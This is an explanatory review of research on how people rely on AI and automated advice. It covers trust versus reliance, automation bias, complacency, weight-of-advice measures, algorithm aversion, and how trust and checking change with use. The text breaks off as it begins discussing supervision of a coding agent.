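# Why people come to rely on AI advice, and how stated confidence persuades them

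## What reliance on machine advice is and how it is measured

Reliance on machine advice means acting on what an automated system recommends, or moving one's own answer towards it. Much of the early research came from aviation, where pilots relied on cockpit automation. In most recent experiments, an AI system reads a scan, forecasts a sale or answers a question, and a person then decides what to do with the result. Researchers want to know when people follow such advice, when they would do better to ignore it, and how following it for a long time affects their own judgement.

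A café manager has to decide how many lunches to prepare for tomorrow. She expects to sell 40. An AI system forecasts 60, and she settles on 45.

Her trust in the system is an attitude, the extent to which she expects it to be right or at least helpful. Her reliance is her behavior, in this case adding five lunches. One can be high when the other is low. She may think highly of the system and still keep to 40 because she knows that the office across the road is closed tomorrow. She may also take its 60 despite thinking little of it, because the supplier is on the phone and she has no time to work out a number herself. Trust also requires something at stake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and a manager is hardly vulnerable if she loses nothing by throwing lunches away.

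It is well documented that people's stated trust in a system can differ from how much they rely on it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed decades of work on automated systems. They found reports of people who chose manual control despite professing high trust, and of others who said they had little trust in a poor system but relied on it anyway, particularly when they had a lot to do. With newer AI systems, attitude and behaviour are loosely linked. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on the system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

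Whether the manager relied on the system well depends on how many lunches she could have sold. If she could have sold 38, she followed wrong advice and would have done better with her own first figure, which is overreliance. If she could have sold 62, she mostly disregarded a forecast that was much better than her own, which is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. A single day proves little, because luck also affects how accurate a forecast turns out to be.

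### Names for the common errors

Automation bias is the use of a machine's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person does something wrong because the machine recommended it. For example, a writer accepts a spell-checker's "correction" of a surname she had spelled correctly. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The same writer leaves "form" where she meant "from" because the spell-checker didn't underline it.

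Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. For example, a bookkeeper is complacent if they check one invoice in fifty when the software misreads one in ten and the sums are large, even if no misreading does any harm that month. Complacency and automation bias overlap considerably, because a person who has stopped checking has little evidence of their own to weigh against the system's output.

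In the older automation literature, "reliance" also has a narrower meaning. Drnec and colleagues use it to mean assuming all is well when there is no alarm, and use "compliance" to mean doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for. Studies of AI advice mostly use "reliance" to include following a recommendation.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of advice from an algorithm that one would have accepted from a person, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis from a doctor but refuses the same diagnosis from a program. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, as when an investor relies more on a price estimate after learning that a computer produced it. Either response can be reasonable, depending on how good the algorithm is.

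Many systems state how confident they are in their advice. A confidence score is a number or label stating how likely a particular recommendation is to be right, such as "fracture, 80%". In studies of advice, a confidence interval is a range around an estimate with a stated chance of containing the true value, such as 60 lunches with a 95% interval from 48 to 72. (Statisticians define the term more strictly.) Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual frequency. A well-calibrated system is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, and 95% of its 95% intervals contain the true value. Calibration is a property of many answers, so nobody can judge it from a single one. Good calibration also doesn't make a system useful. A system that always reports 50% confidence on yes-or-no questions and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it is no more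 accurate than a coin flip.

### The judge-advisor experiment

To measure reliance, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have answered without the advice. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) therefore gives a first answer, receives advice from an adviser, and then gives a final answer. The participant can keep the first answer, adopt the advice or, if the answer is a number, choose a value in between.

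Psychologists used this design to study how people take advice from other people. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), AI researchers adopted the framework, and their studies multiplied from about 2020, typically with a system that predicts labels as the adviser. The design is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance, and 20 of them asked participants for an answer both before and after the advice. Four papers, some of which reported several experiments, showed participants the advice from the start.

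*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains another use for the first answer, besides comparing it with the final one. Researchers can use it to calculate how well someone would have done by combining the information in the human's and the machine's answers in the best possible way, and then see how far short of that the participants fell.

The standard experiment may well understate automation bias, because participants must write down their own answer, and so do some thinking, before they see the advice. Outside the laboratory, many people read the advice before they have formed any view, and skipping that initial thinking is a large part of automation bias. The experiment also leaves little room for errors of omission, because the advice always appears.

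### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For the café manager, this gives (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 5/20 = 0.25, so she moved a quarter of the way from her first estimate to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it. The formula treats her final answer as a weighted average of the advice and her first estimate, here 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45.

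Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give an example in which a person first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The estimate moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.38. They put the common average at 0.2 to 0.3, though averages near 0.4 also occur. These figures come largely from studies of human advisers, and they are low by one simple standard. If two estimates are equally good and their errors are independent, averaging them cancels part of the error, so an adviser as good as oneself deserves a weight of about 0.5. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting.

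People can treat AI advice similarly. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts, saw a recommendation from an "enterprise AI", and then revised their forecasts. Their average weight of advice was 0.38, and their final forecasts were more accurate on average than their first ones. When participants saw recommendations from two AI systems together, they kept about a third of the weight on their own first forecast.

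An average weight can mislead because different behavior can produce the same average. If four people have an average weight of 0.25, each may have moved a quarter of the way toward the advice, or three may have ignored it and one adopted it fully. In the second case, a designer worried about overreliance should worry about one person in four. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model advice-taking in two stages. A person first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises, each with some probability. Only those who compromise then choose a weight between 0 and 1.

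The formula has other problems. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the case drops out, although hearing the same number from the system may well make a person more confident in it. If the manager had reacted against the system and lowered her estimate to 35, the weight she gave the advice would be −0.25. Some researchers set negative values to zero, which raises the average. Others take the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, so her move away from the advice scores 0.25, the same as her move towards it.

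More basically, the weight of advice doesn't measure whether the advice deserved any weight. The manager's weight of 0.25 was too high if she could have sold 38 lunches and much too low if she could have sold 62.

### Measures for choices

When the answer is a choice, such as fracture or no fracture, researchers can't measure how far a person moves toward the advice, so they count cases instead. The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, often called the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the advice.

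A high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean overreliance. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 X-rays with help from the same AI adviser. Alone, each doctor is right on 70, and the adviser is right on 80. The table below sorts these invented cases by who was right initially and shows how often each doctor's final answer matched the advice.

| Doctor's first answer | Advice | Cases | Doctor A accepts | Doctor B accepts |
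|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| right | wrong | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| wrong | right | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **84** | **84** |

Both doctors accept the advice in 84 cases, but Doctor A finishes with 88 right answers and Doctor B with 68, fewer than she would have got without the machine.

In 62 of the 100 cases (56 + 6), the doctor had already reached the adviser's answer before seeing it, so accepting it was not reliance. The switching rate excludes these cases by measuring the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the advice. But this rate is also the same for both doctors, who each disagreed with the adviser 38 times and switched 22 times, or 58%. It does not show that Doctor A switched mostly when the adviser was right and Doctor B mostly when it was wrong.

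To tell them apart, one has to split the cases by whether the advice was right.

| Measure | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice (20 cases) | 40% | 90% |
| Rejection of right advice (80 cases) | 5% | 17.5% |
| Wrong first answer corrected after right advice (24 cases) | 83% | 42% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice (14 cases) | 86% | 14% |

Researchers call the third measure relative AI reliance and the fourth relative self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found relative AI reliance in ten of the 22 papers they examined and relative self-reliance in nine. Thirteen of the papers reported how often people accepted wrong advice, and eight reported how often they rejected right advice.

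The measures differ on the bottom row of the first table, where the doctor and the adviser were both wrong. An older convention counts all six cases as overreliance. Relative self-reliance leaves them out because the doctor would have been wrong even without the advice. Whether these cases are overreliance seems to depend on what else the doctor could have done. She overrelied if a second look at the film or a call to a colleague would have exposed the mistake, but if nothing available would have, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

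Measuring reliance separately for right and wrong advice can change how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases in which the AI system was right. When it was wrong, participants overrode its advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

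The meaning of an acceptance rate also depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose the adviser in the invented example had been right on 98 X-rays. A doctor who accepted its advice 84 times would have rejected it 16 times, and at least 14 of those rejections would have been of right advice, which is underreliance. Had the adviser been right on only 60, at least 24 of the 84 acceptances would have been of wrong advice. The doctor's own skill matters too. A trainee who is right on 50 X-rays when working alone gains 30 right answers by accepting everything from an adviser that is right on 80, but a specialist who is right on 95 loses 15.

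Raees and Papangelis would say that the trainee is not relying appropriately. A person who accepts everything is merely complying, however good the results, because he is not telling right advice from wrong. This is a hard standard to apply if he has no way to tell them apart, since accepting everything is then his best policy. The benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* is fairer here because it compares his results only with how well he could have done using the information that he and the machine had between them. It is also harder to apply, because the researcher has to work out what that information was worth.

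Studies of clinicians show the same gap between agreement and influence. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of these measures to four medical studies with more than 300 clinicians. The clinicians gave an answer, saw the output of an AI system (simulated in most of the studies) and answered again. Their final answers matched the advice in 71% to 81% of cases, but they changed only 6% to 24% of their answers.

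The 6% comes from 12 radiologists who looked for injuries in 120 knee scans. Alone they were right 79% of the time, and the system was right 80% of the time. Two readers with those accuracy rates and unrelated mistakes would agree on about 67% of yes-or-no questions without any contact. The radiologists' final answers agreed with the system's 71% of the time, so nearly all of that agreement could have occurred without the advice. When they handled the advice badly, they mostly ignored it. By the researchers' measure, the odds of a radiologist keeping a wrong first answer against right advice were about seven times the odds of correcting it. A reader who saw only the 71% might have worried instead that the radiologists followed the advice too often.

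Agreement was also high in the heart study, at 79%. In that study, 21 medical professionals read 20 ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) using a system that was right 70% of the time. When they agreed with the system, it was wrong 27% of the time. The largest share of changed answers, 24%, comes from seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays, which is too few readings to support a firm conclusion.

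### What one session cannot show

According to *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026), most experiments on AI-assisted decisions run within a single session and measure accuracy, reliance and trust immediately after exposure. A session can include dozens of decisions, enough to show how people react to the adviser's first mistakes, but not whether that reaction lasts until the following week or whether people check the advice less and less over several months.

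Some changes can be seen only over repeated sessions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, participants in every experimental group rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful from one session to the next. But rising ratings of a chatbot do not establish that people relied on it more.

A harder problem is that no measure of reliance would reveal a decline in a person's own judgement. Suppose the café manager uses her forecasting system for a year, and her weight of advice is 0.25 in both January and December. Her reliance has not changed. But because she knows the machine's figure is coming, she may have stopped thinking about the weather and the office across the road, and her first estimates may have become much worse. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* makes the same criticism of the few studies that follow people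 over time, which track whether users rely on the AI system appropriately but leave open whether users can still reason without it.

To separate what people can do with an AI adviser from what they can do after using it, researchers have to take the adviser away and test them again. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) did this over four weeks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged news items alone, discussed the same items with an AI chatbot and judged them again, and then judged new items without help.

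Such studies lose many participants. Of the 105 people who began this one, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks, which left 67. Those who stay for a month may differ from those who leave, perhaps by liking the system more. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a survey of ways to gather such data, lists drop-out among the main difficulties and notes that controlled studies typically last weeks. Studies that short could all miss a decline in judgement that takes a year of daily use to develop.

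## How trust rises and falls with an adviser's record

When the café manager installs her forecasting system, she has no record to judge it by. Her expectations depend on how the supplier described it, what she thinks computers are good at, and how well similar tools have served her. After a few weeks, she can also remember days when the forecast was close and days when it was badly wrong.

### Trust before there is a record

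Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, isolated the effect of a label by keeping the advice the same and changing only the description of its source. The 202 participants first estimated a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier experiment and one pound below the person's actual weight. Some participants read that the figure was other people's average estimate, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, since averaging is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.30 when participants thought the advice came from people and 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm.

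Even a weight of 0.45 was too low, since people should give 0.5 to a single adviser as good as themselves and far more to the average of 415 guesses. Logg and colleagues found the same preference when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. When they asked active researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers predicted the opposite.

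The preference for an algorithm's advice has limits. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on it less than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. The preference also depends on the task. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. One study asked people to imagine themselves as patients, and they followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because a friend may know a person's taste better than a program does, and it is unclear how much weight a single doctor's opinion deserves.

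How an adviser is labelled sometimes makes no detectable difference to how much weight people give its advice. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Peter Zhang (2023) gave 118 students multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, with advice from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. He described the adviser to some students as an "AI chatbot" and to others as an "expert", and both groups gave its advice about the same weight. Each step up a scale of familiarity with chatbots, such as from having heard of them to having used them, went with about 5 percentage points more weight on the advice, though the evidence is weak (95% confidence interval 0 to 9.9 points). This association appeared only among students who thought a chatbot was advising them, which makes sense, because using ChatGPT teaches a student nothing about an unnamed expert.

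*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) attributes the difference between people's use of AI and human advice largely to their prior beliefs. This may explain why labelling advice as AI or human has different effects in different studies. A sample split between enthusiasts and sceptics could show no average effect even if the label influenced nearly everyone.

A supplier can also shape expectations by stating how reliable a system is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated warehouse experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants that an automated aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable. The aid was actually 75% reliable for everyone. After using it, the people who had heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% estimated it more accurately. The 60% group may have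 stayed near the figure they were given. But the 75% group started with the right figure and still ended up below it, which suggests that something about using the aid lowered their opinion of it.

### What a visible error does

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes puts people off it. In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. The algorithm, a statistical model, competed with them to forecast from real past applicants' applications how well those applicants had done on the course.

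The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first made 15 forecasts and, after each, saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the student's actual result. The second saw only the model's forecasts and the results, and the third only their own forecasts and the results. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants, with a bonus of a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the actual result.

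Across the five studies, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Attachment to their own forecasts can't fully explain this, because in one study the human alternative was another participant. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. In their driving example, someone who picks a slow route to work will probably shrug it off, but may stop using a GPS that picked the same route.

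This result and Logg and colleagues' finding can both hold, although they look like opposites. In the photograph experiment, people judged advice from a source with no record. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control participants, who also had no record to go on, chose the algorithm more often than the human. The aversion appeared after people had watched the algorithm err.

The two experiments also compare different things. Logg and colleagues mostly compared an algorithm with other people, while Dietvorst and colleagues mostly had participants choose between an algorithm and themselves. People tend to overrate their own judgement relative to any adviser's, so someone may well prefer an algorithm to a stranger but still trust herself more than either. When Logg and colleagues asked participants to choose between their own estimate and an algorithm's, the preference for the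 algorithm weakened. Dietvorst's participants also had to choose one forecaster for all ten applicants, whereas a person revising an estimate can move part of the way towards the advice.

It is reasonable to lose some confidence in a model after seeing it err. Someone who expected nearly perfect forecasts has learned that the model is less accurate than that. But people make a mistake if they then choose a forecaster whose errors are worse.

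Zhang and colleagues call this expectation the "perfect automation" schema, the assumption that a machine will perform flawlessly, which makes each error count for more than it should. If this is right, a label that raises trust at the start could also make the later fall steeper. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among managers revising sales forecasts. The managers responded mainly to how well the forecasts had performed. But when forecasts performed poorly, managers adjusted those from an AI system more than equally poor ones from a traditional model.

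Still, people don't always stop relying on an adviser after seeing it make a mistake. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which participants agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a human, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. Errors can also reduce trust in a human expert who uses AI. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI assistant supported a human expert, and mistaken advice lowered participants' opinion of the expert's own knowledge.

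### Learning over a run of cases

The idea that trust follows performance is older than today's AI advisers. Zhang and colleagues cite Lee and Moray's work on automation, among others, for the view that reliability is a critical component of trust. They cite Dzindolet and colleagues for the finding that failures on easy tasks damage trust more than failures on hard ones, because people notice the easy-task failures more readily. Logg and colleagues credit Dzindolet's group with showing, more than a decade before Dietvorst's paper, that people turn to human judgement after seeing an algorithm err.

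In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), Patricia Kahr and her colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology tracked people's trust in AI advice over a series of 20 criminal cases. Participants estimated the jail term in each case with advice from a system of either high or low accuracy. They trusted the accurate system more. Their stated trust in it rose over the series, and their reliance on it did not decline.

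In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after receiving advice from a system that was generally good but made errors either early or late in the series. People reported less trust in the system after both early and late errors, but their trust recovered quickly. They followed its advice less only after early errors, and this reliance also recovered.

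Simple counting could explain why early errors harm trust more. An adviser's accuracy falls from 100% to 67% if it is right twice and then wrong, but only to 92% if it is right twelve times first. Someone who judged an adviser only by its accuracy would therefore be more tolerant of late errors. Indiana University reports the same pattern in a summary of research on the timing of AI errors, but gives no figures.

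In Peter Zhang's ChatGPT experiment, students relied more on an adviser with a better record. They saw the correct answer after every question. From the advice each student had seen so far, Zhang calculated how accurate that student should by then expect the adviser to be. For every 10 percentage points this figure rose, students put about 6 points more weight on advice from the "AI chatbot" and 5 points more on advice from the "expert". The difference between the two could easily be due to chance, so students seem to have learned from the record in much the same way under either label. Whether the most recent piece of advice had been right also had a separate effect on reliance.

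### An illustrative rule

A simple rule shows where this kind of learning can lead. The rule is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let T stand for trust, from 0 to 1, understood as the chance a user gives the adviser of being right on the next question. Trust rises slowly after successes and falls faster after errors:

after an apparent success, T rises by 0.05 × (1 − T)

after a noticed error, T falls by 0.15 × T

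Suppose the adviser is right 90% of the time and the user notices every error. At T = 0.75, a success adds 0.0125 and an error removes 0.1125, nine times as much. Since there are nine successes for every error, the gains and losses cancel out, and T settles around 0.75, though it still rises or falls with each result.

Now suppose the user notices only some of the errors, and the rest pass for successes. If n is the share of all answers that the user notices to be wrong, T stops drifting where the average gain equals the average loss:

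0.05 × (1 − n) × (1 − T) = 0.15 × n × T

Solving for T gives

T = (1 − n) / (1 + 2n)

| Adviser's accuracy | Errors noticed | Noticed errors as a share of all answers | T settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | all | 10% | 0.75 |
| 90% | one in three | 3.3% | about 0.91 |
| 90% | none | 0% | approaches 1 |
| 70% | all | 30% | about 0.44 |
| 70% | one in ten | 3% | about 0.92 |

A user who notices every error made by the adviser that is right 90% of the time trusts it too little. One who notices a third of the errors trusts it about as much as it deserves, but only because the errors they miss happen to offset how harshly they penalize it for the rest. One who notices none comes to trust it completely. An adviser that is right only 70% of the time can end up more trusted than this one if its mistakes are harder to spot.

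These results depend on counting an unnoticed error as a success. Suppose instead that the user checks one answer in three at random, and unchecked answers leave T unchanged. A tenth of the checked answers will be wrong, so T again settles at 0.75, but more slowly. Missing feedback raises trust only when people take it as a sign that the advice was right.

The café manager could easily do this. If she prepares 60 lunches on the system's advice and throws 20 away, the error is obvious. If she prepares only 45 and sells them all, the forecast of 60 looks right. But she can't see how many she would have sold if she had made more, and it might have been only 46.

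### How well the rule fits the evidence

Laboratory studies often supply feedback that ordinary life doesn't. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for example, users learned after every problem whether they and the AI system had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When feedback is this complete, the rule predicts that people will trust a good adviser too little, and Peter Zhang found such underreliance. His students, who saw every correct answer, gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved and could have scored better by trusting it more. Egocentric discounting, which people also apply to human advisers, probably explains part of the shortfall.

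The finding that errors on easy tasks lower trust more fits the rule better. Users notice a mistake on an easy question because they know the answer, but they may accept a wrong answer to a hard one. This is a problem for people who need advice mainly on hard questions, because the adviser's errors on those questions are the least likely to lower their trust.

A direct test would give two groups the same long run of advice and tell only one of them which answers were right. Dietvorst's experiment comes fairly close. People who saw the model's results chose it less often than people who saw none. But his control group hadn't used the model at all, so the comparison can't show whether trust would have grown as people received more answers without feedback.

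Evidence from everyday use is weaker. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute of technology in three waves over about six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, because some people dropped out and others joined. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% in the first wave to 96% in the third, but some of that rise may reflect changes in who answered rather than in individual habits. People can also use a tool daily without trusting it more.

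Respondents' judgments of their own answers are more relevant to the rule. Each wave included four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty, which respondents could solve with ChatGPT's help. On the hardest, 47.8% of answers were correct, but the share of respondents who believed their answer was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher. The share who thought they could prove their answer correct was 13.8 points lower than the share who believed it was correct. Some people therefore seem to have accepted answers they could not verify, as the rule assumes.

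The belief and accuracy figures need caution because they may describe different groups of people. Hümmer and colleagues asked only those who had used ChatGPT whether they thought the solution was correct. The reported accuracy rates correspond to whole numbers of people out of 21 for the three easier problems and out of 23 for the hardest, which suggests that the groups varied even between problems. The study included no statistical tests. It also had no comparison group without AI, and people can be overconfident about difficult mathematics without a chatbot's help.

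The rule is clearly wrong about the timing of errors. An error lowers T by 0.075 when T is 0.5 and by 0.135 when T is 0.9, so the rule makes late errors more damaging. Kahr and colleagues found that late errors were less damaging and that people recovered from them faster. Recovery under the rule is also too slow. A single error at 0.9 lowers T to 0.765, and T needs 17 successes in a row to return to 0.9, more than the total number of cases in Kahr's experiment.

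A better rule would be to adjust trust less as the record grows longer, though someone with a long and mostly good record in mind would then be slow to react if the system got worse. The findings in *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, Kahr's doctoral dissertation of December 2025, are consistent with this. Besides the legal experiments, it includes a delivery-planning study with four sessions over two weeks, in which the system's performance changed. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led them to rely on the system too much or too little for a time. People also became more tolerant of errors as they grew familiar with the system, and Kahr warns that this tolerance isn't always appropriate.

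Familiarity may explain the result that fits the rule least well. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr et al., 2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years. They could clearly describe its flaws, yet had come to trust it. Perhaps they had learned where it tended to go wrong, so they learned nothing new from a familiar error. Frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted their trust, possibly because each change made what they had learned less useful. Interviews can't establish how much the experts relied on the system, and despite trusting it, they sometimes overrode correct decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being.

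Knowing how often an adviser is right also does little to show which of its answers are wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that Merritt's group tracked how people adjusted their trust as an automated aid's reliability changed, and found no evidence that these adjustments predicted how well people caught its failures. In Peter Zhang's study, students saw the correct answer after every question, but they put only about 3 percentage points more weight on right advice than on wrong advice once he accounted for their experience of the adviser.

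## How repeated use changes checking and judgement

To find out whether a piece of advice is wrong, a person has to work out her own answer, look it up or ask somebody. People tend to check less as using an adviser becomes routine, and some researchers think they also lose the ability to check well.

### Why people check less

Checking advice takes effort, and when the adviser is good, most checks find no mistakes. A translator who compares 40 machine-translated paragraphs with the originals and finds no mistakes has little reason to check the next 40 as closely.

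Rare errors are hard to catch even for someone who is still trying. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) writes about people who supervise automated factories and cockpits. She cites vigilance research by Mackworth, which found that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She adds that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

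Clicking "approve" on AI advice can become a habit, and on-screen questions that ask users to think again first may not prevent it. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* raises the concern that users who see the same questions repeatedly may learn to answer them without thinking, much as people dismiss familiar computer warnings.

A person's other work also affects how they check automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran two experiments using a PC flight simulation. Forty participants worked through four 30-minute sessions. They did a manual tracking task and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions,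 either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied. But when people only had to watch the systems, they caught failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied. So they were able to spot the failures, but did it badly when they had two other tasks and the aid's reliability stayed constant.

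Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. A machine's good performance may not fully explain why people relax, because the constant condition included a low level of reliability as well as a high one. A routine that keeps missing malfunctions needs close watching whether or not its miss rate changes. Perhaps the variable routine's periods of low reliability reminded people that it could fail.

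Later research points to attention as the main mechanism. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the automated part of the screen than operators who caught them. Two research groups moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but this didn't eliminate the problem. People can look at a display while thinking about something else. In another study Merritt and colleagues describe, participants caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

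According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

Attitudes to checking also differ between people. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would monitor various automated systems in imagined busy situations. Those whose general attitudes favoured monitoring said they would check more often (a correlation of 0.42). How much people liked automation for lightening their workload was not significantly related to their answers. A person may therefore welcome the help and still intend to check it, although the study measured only intentions.

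### When a check is worth making

Checking less can also be the right decision. Suppose a bookkeeper uses software that reads invoices and enters the amounts. She gains on average by checking an invoice if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the software has misread it, d is the chance that her check catches the mistake, L is the loss from a mistake that gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

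If she catches 80% of mistakes, each mistake costs $200, and each check costs $4 of her time, checking breaks even at an error rate of 4 / (0.8 × 200) = 0.025, or 2.5%. At an error rate of 10%, a $4 check saves $16 on average. At 1%, it saves only $1.60, so she loses an average of $2.40 per invoice checked.

A heavier workload raises c, because time spent checking is taken from other work. In the last week of the tax year, a check might cost her $10 in delayed work. The break-even rate then rises to 6.25%, so she could reasonably approve invoices without checking them that she would have checked a month earlier. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which system performance was worse with a computer aid than without it, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer.

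The psychologist Neville Moray objected on similar grounds to treating missed failures as proof of complacency. An operator with several tasks and a very reliable machine should look at the machine only occasionally, and will therefore miss some of its failures. The bookkeeper, for example, misses one mistake in five even if she checks every invoice. When the error rate is 1%, her cheapest policy is to check none, so she misses every mistake.

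To call someone complacent, a researcher therefore needs to know how often the person checked, usually by recording eye movements or clicks, and how often they should have checked, given the error rate, the stakes and the other work that checking would displace. An error that got through doesn't show that they checked too little. Merritt and colleagues make the related point that inferring complacency from an error is somewhat circular if the definition already includes the error. A fair judgement of the person also depends on what they could have known. A bookkeeper whose supplier told her the error rate was 1% when it was 10% has checked too little, but it's hard to blame her.

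Checking also helps show whether the error rate has changed, a benefit the rule above leaves out. Suppose the bookkeeper handles 500 invoices a month at an error rate of 1% and checks 20 of them at random. These checks cost her $48 a month more than they save. If an update then raises the error rate to 10%, she has an 81% chance of catching at least one mistake in the first month. She had a 15% chance at the old rate, so one mistake doesn't prove that the rate has changed, but it gives her a reason to look further. If she checks nothing, she may not notice the change, even though checking every invoice would now save her $6,000 a month. Occasional checks can therefore be worthwhile even when each one loses money on average, particularly for AI systems that suppliers update often.

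*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied Moray's kind of test to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identified the one with the lowest penalty. Using data from earlier experiments, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is inconsistent with complacency, according to the paper.

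People seem to have been learning to manage several tasks at once. The result is decent evidence against the idea that they watch carefully at first and then relax as they come to trust the machine. But people can improve and still check too little. The model's best strategy was also the same whether or not the automation was reliable, while the bookkeeper's best strategy depends heavily on the error rate. Whether a person counts as complacent can therefore depend on which model of good checking the researcher uses.

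### How users supervise a coding agent

Software developers face the same choice many times a day when they use a coding agent, an AI system that does programming work for them. The AI company Anthropic makes one called Claude Code, and in a later report put average use at 20 hours a week. By default, users have to approve each action before Claude Code takes it, but they can turn on auto-approve to let it continue without asking.

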